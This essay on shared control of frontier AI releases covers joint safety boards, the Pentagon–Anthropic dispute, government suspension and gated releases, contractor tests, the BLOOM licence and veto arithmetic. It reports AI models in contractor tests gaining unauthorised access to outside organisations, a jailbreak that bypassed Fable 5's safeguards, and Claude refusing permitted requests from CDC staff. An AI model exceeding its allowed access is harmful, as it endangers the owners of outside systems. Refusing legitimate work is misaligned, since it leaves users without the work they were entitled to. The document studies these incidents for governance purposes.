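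### The three GPT-4 features

In late 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. Altman also had not told the directors about the Indian trial.

Hagey published the original account in *The Wall Street Journal*, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #12*. Her account draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Altman does not seem to have answered this claim in public. The directors who replaced Toner and her allies had defended his candour in 2024, before Hagey's account appeared. Altman could have made an honest mistake, for instance by counting features he expected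 the joint board to approve.

The episode is slightly encouraging about the DSB itself. It had not approved two features that OpenAI's chief executive wanted, so it was not approving everything submitted to it. Whether it had refused them or just hadn't finished its review is not public. The failure was that OpenAI's directors heard about the DSB's decisions from an executive with a stake in them. If the DSB had sent its minutes straight to the directors, Toner would not have needed to investigate.

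Natasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified more broadly that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to a 2026 report in Piedmont Exedra.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

In the same trial, over Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified about another dispute. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4, and adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then in charge of legal affairs, whose account did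 not match Altman's.

Both reports describe the reviewers as OpenAI's own safety board. The reviewers were probably the DSB, which reviewed frontier models before release at the time, but the reports don't say so.

Murati was in a good position to know what had happened, because she supervised OpenAI's safety teams and led its partnership with Microsoft. She testified under oath, though by then she was running a rival company. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt by Musk to undermine a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well have been Musk's motive, but it doesn't rebut Murati's testimony. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with Toner's and Ilya Sutskever's, to attack Altman's credibility.

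Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's reported testimony supports only the narrower accusation that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had to assume that Molo's version was correct, but his principle is surely right, because nobody knows before a safety review which models are safe enough to skip it.

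The disputes over India and GPT-4 Turbo both concern what counts as a release. Microsoft might have regarded a small trial inside a search engine as an experiment, and OpenAI might have regarded GPT-4 Turbo as an update to a model that the DSB had already approved. A written rule on trials and revised models would have settled most of this in advance. The companies may have had one, but they did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company broke it.

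The safety board's reviews may have improved with practice. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026).

### Microsoft's seat in OpenAI's boardroom

After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024. Bass (2024) reports in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* that Microsoft praised the new board's progress in a letter to OpenAI and wrote that its "limited role as an observer" was no longer necessary. Apple also dropped its plan to take a similar role.

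Bass attributes the decision partly to regulators. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were worried about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI and pressing the companies to show that they were independent of each other. An observer cannot vote on a launch, but Microsoft's observer could have asked questions if OpenAI's directors discussed skipping a review. OpenAI instead offered regular meetings with its partners and investors, which it said would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security", but OpenAI's managers choose what to present at such meetings.

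The seat would have done little to prevent the Indian trial, because it let Microsoft observe OpenAI, not the other way around. Still, the case shows why any joint review between companies is difficult to enforce. Each partner needs to know a lot about the other's unreleased products, and competition authorities may treat that closeness as evidence of control.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

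Until October 2025, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. In theory, the board could have cut Microsoft off from the most capable models by declaring that one of them was AGI.

The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI no longer has to give Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power.

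The panel prevents OpenAI from escaping its obligations with a convenient declaration, which is a reasonable protection for an investor. But it is not a safety board, because it assesses whether a system has reached a level of general ability, and a model like Kestrel could be very good at breaking into software while falling well short of that level. Even after a verified declaration, Microsoft would be free to use the model. The phrase about guardrails might allow OpenAI to insist on safeguards, depending on who decides what is "appropriate". The announcement did not say who decides this or name the panel's members.

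Schizer also criticised the 2025 terms at the trial. He said OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value, including future revenue if the company achieves AGI, without properly evaluating what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. Neither point concerned control over releases, which is harder to value.

In April 2026, the companies loosened the arrangement further. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may offer its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI, so the panel's verdict now matters less.

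It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Neither company appears to have announced the DSB's closure or recently confirmed that the board still reviews models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. Each company has since published its own safety framework, which leaves the final decision to that company's executives. The DSB could continue alongside these frameworks, but its approval would be an extra step, and outsiders cannot check what legal force it has.

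Microsoft has also been developing more of its own models. In September 2026, its AI division released a draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft's 2023 description of the DSB concerned OpenAI's frontier models, and it is not clear that OpenAI would have any say over Microsoft's models.

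### What would make a joint review binding

A joint review binds two companies only if both must submit to it, each finds out when the other has not, and a breach has consequences. The reported cases show weaknesses in all three conditions. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without a review, and OpenAI's chief executive allegedly tried to bypass one for GPT-4 Turbo. The DSB learned of the Indian trial from complaints about Bing's behaviour, and OpenAI's directors did not learn of it from Altman. Microsoft is not reported to have faced any penalty.

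The last two conditions depend on each other. Suppose the search company would gain $10 million by launching Kestrel two weeks before the joint board finishes its review. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make launching early unprofitable on average. If the developer is certain to find out, anything above $10 million is enough. But if the only result of discovery is late approval by the board, the penalty is zero, and better monitoring makes no difference. A board may have good reasons to approve a harmless trial late, but if it does so routinely, asking first becomes optional in practice.

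The developer would find out most reliably if it ran Kestrel on its own servers and the search company had to send every request there. With Microsoft and OpenAI, the arrangement was closer to the reverse, since OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's computing infrastructure. In principle, Microsoft was better placed to notice unusual activity by OpenAI than OpenAI was to notice a quiet test inside Bing.

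The injured company must also be willing to impose the penalty. OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its next model, but it needed Microsoft's money and computing power, and withholding it would probably have broken their contract. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, showed the imbalance when he reassured customers after Altman's dismissal that "we have all the IP rights and all the capability", as quoted by The American Bazaar. He also said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", a remark he defended in court as an attempt to tell customers they could rely on Microsoft.

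A penalty would be easier to enforce if the two companies agreed on it before any dispute. Kestrel's developer and the search company could agree, for example, that an unreviewed launch automatically suspends the search company's access for 30 days and that both boards of directors receive a report. The developer would need to accept an equivalent penalty for its own breaches, such as a delay to its next release, or the search company would have little reason to sign. They would also need a third party to decide whether a breach had occurred, because otherwise each would be judging a partner it depended on.

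## Governments, contractors and consortia that share a model

Microsoft and OpenAI at least had a joint board where they could raise disagreements. A developer may share a model with an army, a testing firm or a thousand volunteers without any such body, and then each party's influence depends on what it can do on its own. Suppose Kestrel's developer sells a version of the model to a defence ministry, which runs it on a cloud company's servers.

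| Source of control | What it lets a party do with Kestrel | What the developer's safety team can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Run, copy or retrain the model | The developer's own copies and future versions, but not the ministry's copy |
| Hosting | Watch requests, add filters, switch the model off | Only what the ministry and the cloud company allow |
| Contract | End supply or sue over a breach | The terms, if the lawyers ask for advice before signing |
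| Use policy | Forbid particular uses | The wording, but enforcement needs monitoring or a lawsuit |
| Funding | Threaten to withhold money | Very little, since executives deal with investors and large customers |
| Law | Order others to stop, restrict or supply the model | Evidence for a regulator or court |

The safety team has the most control before the developer hands over a copy. In January it can influence what Kestrel learns, and in May it can help draft the contract, but by July the ministry's engineers could remove a filter that runs on their own machines. After that, the team depends on the ministry keeping its promises or wanting the next version. A law can override the other five sources, but only for parties under its jurisdiction.

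### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how little control Anthropic kept over Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Once it has supplied a model, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring system gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had only a contractual promise that its use policy would be followed.

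By January 2026 that policy allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

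Anthropic gave different reasons for restricting Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. A developer's evaluators are well placed to make that claim because they know how the model fails. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This may be true, but it is an argument about what the law should be, and safety researchers have no special right to settle it. The company also claimed the ordinary freedom of a supplier to refuse a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

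The Pentagon claimed that elected leaders and the people they appoint decide how the army fights, within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, objected to a suggestion that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander could reasonably find such a requirement intolerable. However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the use policy itself.

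The Pentagon has a strong claim to exclude a supplier from its operations, but that alone does not entitle it to force the supplier to sell. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, it can buy from someone else. Hegseth went further and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat it as essential.

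Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

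### Two courts and two supply chain laws

The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and Lin saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract terms and written that "we are very close here". She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

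A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

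The courts disagreed less about the facts than the results suggest. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it. The majority in Washington worried about how the company designs its models, and Anthropic does train each replacement. The government could also point to 2025 incidents in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, which should catch plain refusals like these but might miss a subtle one.

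The majority's reasoning is a problem for safety teams because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can now count as a reason to exclude the supplier. Such training is one of the few safeguards that still work after a customer has its own copy of the model. A use policy can't physically stop the customer from using that copy however it likes.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk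 Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

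### How the government took Fable 5 offline

The government was a customer in the Pentagon dispute, but in June 2026 it acted as a regulator. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

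The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models, so it already had two of the six sources of control. It seems to have had more effect by talking to an official who could use a third, the law.

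The government claimed the right to decide on national security grounds, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic at first said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, as IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reports. Its staff then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. If this is right, the suspension removed little danger. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was offline, and officials may have known things they could not publish.

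Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. During that time, Anthropic's safeguards staff had unusual influence, because the company could resume sales only after they had satisfied the government. But the staff had not chosen to halt sales themselves, and Anthropic's tests implied that they would not have.

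The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Read literally, it would have barred any foreign safety researchers from using the model whose safeguards they had to improve. A government that wants a developer to fix a model quickly should exempt the employees who can do that work.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next release went more smoothly, partly because the company agreed to wait. In early June, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government approved each partner individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next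 Web (2026).

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government then gave "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

In its announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It complied with the request because that seemed the surest way to release the model widely within weeks, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI thus claimed the authority to decide as a company that answers to its customers, while the government claimed it because a model so good at finding security flaws concerns the whole country.

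The government had real, though not formal, authority over OpenAI's launch. No law obliged the company to wait, but two weeks earlier the government had taken a rival's model off the market in an afternoon, so few executives would have treated its request as optional.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the whole approach felt "very ad hoc". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI defended government control in principle, arguing that a sport needs a referee who doesn't play for one of the teams. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside tests find unacceptable risks, so his company objected to how officials had used such a power.

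Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would rather give neither side full control. She suggested that an agency with technical expertise assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because people checking a model before a release will be pushed to finish quickly. For Kestrel, an assessment in April would have found the weak filter before anyone was under pressure to launch.

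Anthropic proposed a narrower remedy. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for judging a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many harmful tasks it works for
- how easily an attacker could put it to use
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first. With a scale agreed in advance, safety staff could contest a government order on grounds that officials had already accepted, and companies would know when to expect one. But officials may hesitate to adopt the scale because it was written largely by the companies it would be used to judge.

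### Tests run by a contractor

A developer may also share an unreleased model with a firm that tests it. Irregular, an AI security firm, was involved in the 2026 tests in which Anthropic's models were accidentally left connected to the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

In such a test, a danger can easily end up as neither company's responsibility. The developer chooses the model and knows best what it might attempt, while the contractor often builds the test environment and knows best what is connected to it. If the developer assumes that the contractor has checked that the environment is isolated, and the contractor assumes that the model will follow its instructions, both can do their usual work carefully and still miss the danger.

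Anthropic suspended its outside cyber evaluations afterwards, and in doing so accepted responsibility for whether testing continued, regardless of who had made the original mistake. This seems right, because the developer can withdraw the model at any time, while a contractor that stops a test risks annoying a paying client. The contractor still has duties, since it may be the first to see that something has gone wrong.

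Kestrel's developer could write these duties into the contract. The contractor would prove that the model is isolated before each test, and a named person at the developer would check the proof. Both parties would watch the test. Either could stop it alone, but both would have to agree to restart it. The contract should also name who warns the owners of any outside system the model reaches, because those owners are not party to it and may not know that anything has happened.

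### BigScience and the licence for BLOOM

BigScience went much further in sharing decisions. From May 2021, more than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face started the project with two French public computing bodies, which provided time on a state supercomputer. BigScience described itself as a research workshop rather than a consortium, and it was not a legal entity.

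About 30 working groups divided up the decisions. Each had chairs and dealt with a subject such as data, model design, evaluation or ethics, and participants could join several. Speakers of a language could get it added to the training data if enough of them volunteered to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. Participants therefore gained influence largely by doing the work. The project also adopted an ethical charter to guide choices that the groups made separately. The supercomputer grant limited how long BLOOM could train, and volunteers could not change that limit by voting.

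Participants with legal and technical expertise wrote a new licence for BLOOM. Anyone could download, use and modify the model, but not for certain listed purposes, including giving medical advice and supporting law enforcement or immigration decisions. Anyone who shared a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on its users. Many open-source advocates do not consider BLOOM open source because their definition rules out limits on the purpose of use.

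BigScience's rules probably had more moral legitimacy than a use policy written by one company's executives, because people from many countries and professions helped to make them. But they were also harder to enforce, because once BigScience published the weights in July 2022, nobody could see how people used their copies or take the copies back. A court could enforce the licence, but only if someone noticed a breach and paid for a lawsuit, and an informal workshop is poorly equipped to do either.

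We can learn little from BLOOM about how such a group would handle a dangerous model. BLOOM was not especially capable even for its time, so nobody had to decide whether to abandon a year's work because of an evaluator's findings. If BigScience had built Kestrel, the evaluation group's warning would have stopped mattering as soon as one volunteer with access published the weights.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

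The Frontier Model Forum has far fewer members, and they compete with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum publishes recommended safety practices, funds research and helps members exchange information. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

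The forum can set conditions for joining, such as a commitment to safety, but it has no known power to inspect a member, order a test, delay a release or impose a fine. If Kestrel's developer belonged to it, the head of safety could warn her counterparts about attacks on the filter and quote a recommended practice to her chief executive, but he could still launch on 1 June. The forum could presumably do no more than expel the company, and members that fund and help run an organisation have little reason to let it punish them more harshly.

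Under competition law, an agreement among rivals to postpone their products could look like a cartel, even if they made it for good reasons. A government could solve this by passing a law that required or permitted such agreements, but the forum cannot.

### Who would run an international laboratory?

Some researchers want governments to build or study advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised version, a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. A refusal to release Kestrel would then be final, because no rival could launch a similar model. A mistaken approval would be just as hard to correct, because no other laboratory would have a comparable model to check the result against. The paper sets aside whether states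 could agree to the ban.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more modest AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers from many countries computing power and access to advanced models. The project could learn a lot about Kestrel, but the developer would keep the weights and the right to release them. It would resemble an international team of outside assessors and would depend on companies agreeing to give it access.

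Where states own the laboratory, the voting rule matters a great deal. At CERN, the European physics laboratory that many of these proposals cite, each member state has one vote on the council. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest learning from Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which votes depended on investment. The United States at first had about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any such decision but not make one alone, and the other members could block one if together they had more than 26.5 per cent.

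That compromise would attract a country that leads in AI and doesn't want the others to outvote it. If releasing a model needs 73.5 per cent of the vote, the leading country can veto releases, but if stopping a release needs that share, it can force a launch against everybody else's wishes. The founders would have to specify which decision the threshold applies to. They would also have to define the powers of the laboratory's own safety staff, because delegates can be as impatient to beat a rival country as chief executives are to beat a rival company.

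### Three safety teams and one model

Suppose that a search company, a government laboratory and Kestrel's developer own Kestrel jointly, and that each has its own safety team. Each team detects a real danger with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe release with probability 0.1. Assume for now that their judgements are independent.

Suppose three parties review each release independently, and each misses 30 per cent of dangerous releases and objects to 10 per cent of safe ones. If any party can veto a release, together they block 97.3 per cent of dangerous releases (1 − 0.3³), but also 27.1 per cent of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If it takes two objections to stop a release, they block 78.4 per cent of dangerous releases and only 2.8 per cent of safe ones.

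Whether a veto or majority rule is better depends on the stakes. If 100 of 1,000 proposed releases are dangerous, the veto stops about 19 more dangerous releases than majority rule does, but it also blocks about 219 more safe ones. The veto is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 12 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is surely true of a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but it may not be true of one that sometimes gives rude answers. A consortium could reserve the veto for a short list of severe dangers and settle everything else by majority.

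Now suppose that each party has its own copy of Kestrel and can release it alone. Even if better tests reduce each party's chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model to 0.2, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent. With ten parties it would be 89 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic party decides for everyone, because a veto by one party can't stop another from releasing its own copy.

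It is optimistic to assume that the three teams judge independently, because they may use the same tests, hire the same contractor or fear the same competitor. The table compares independent judgements with two other cases. In the middle column, all three teams accept the result of one shared test half the time, and in the last column they always do.

| Rule and outcome | Independent judgements | Shared result half the time | Shared result every time |
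|---|---|---|---|
| Any party can veto: dangers caught | 97.3% | 83.7% | 70% |
| Any party can veto: safe releases blocked | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |
| Majority rule: dangers caught | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
| Majority rule: safe releases blocked | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Each can release alone: a dangerous model gets out | 48.8% | 34.4% | 20% |

When the three parties' safety teams always reach the same result, a veto and a majority vote work equally well, because the parties are in effect one. The second and third signatures only make the release look more thoroughly checked. Shared errors do make it safer for several parties to hold copies of the model, since the parties are less likely to disagree, but the model is still released whenever the common test is wrong.

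The parties would do better to run different tests and share the findings. If any team that finds a danger can prove it to the other two, the three teams catch 97.3 per cent of dangers even under majority rule. They can also examine a false alarm and dismiss it. With the better tests, a party acting alone would release a dangerous Kestrel only if all three teams had missed the danger, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Logs of attacks that beat the filter could prove a danger, but the search company might withhold them from a competitor, and the government laboratory might classify them.
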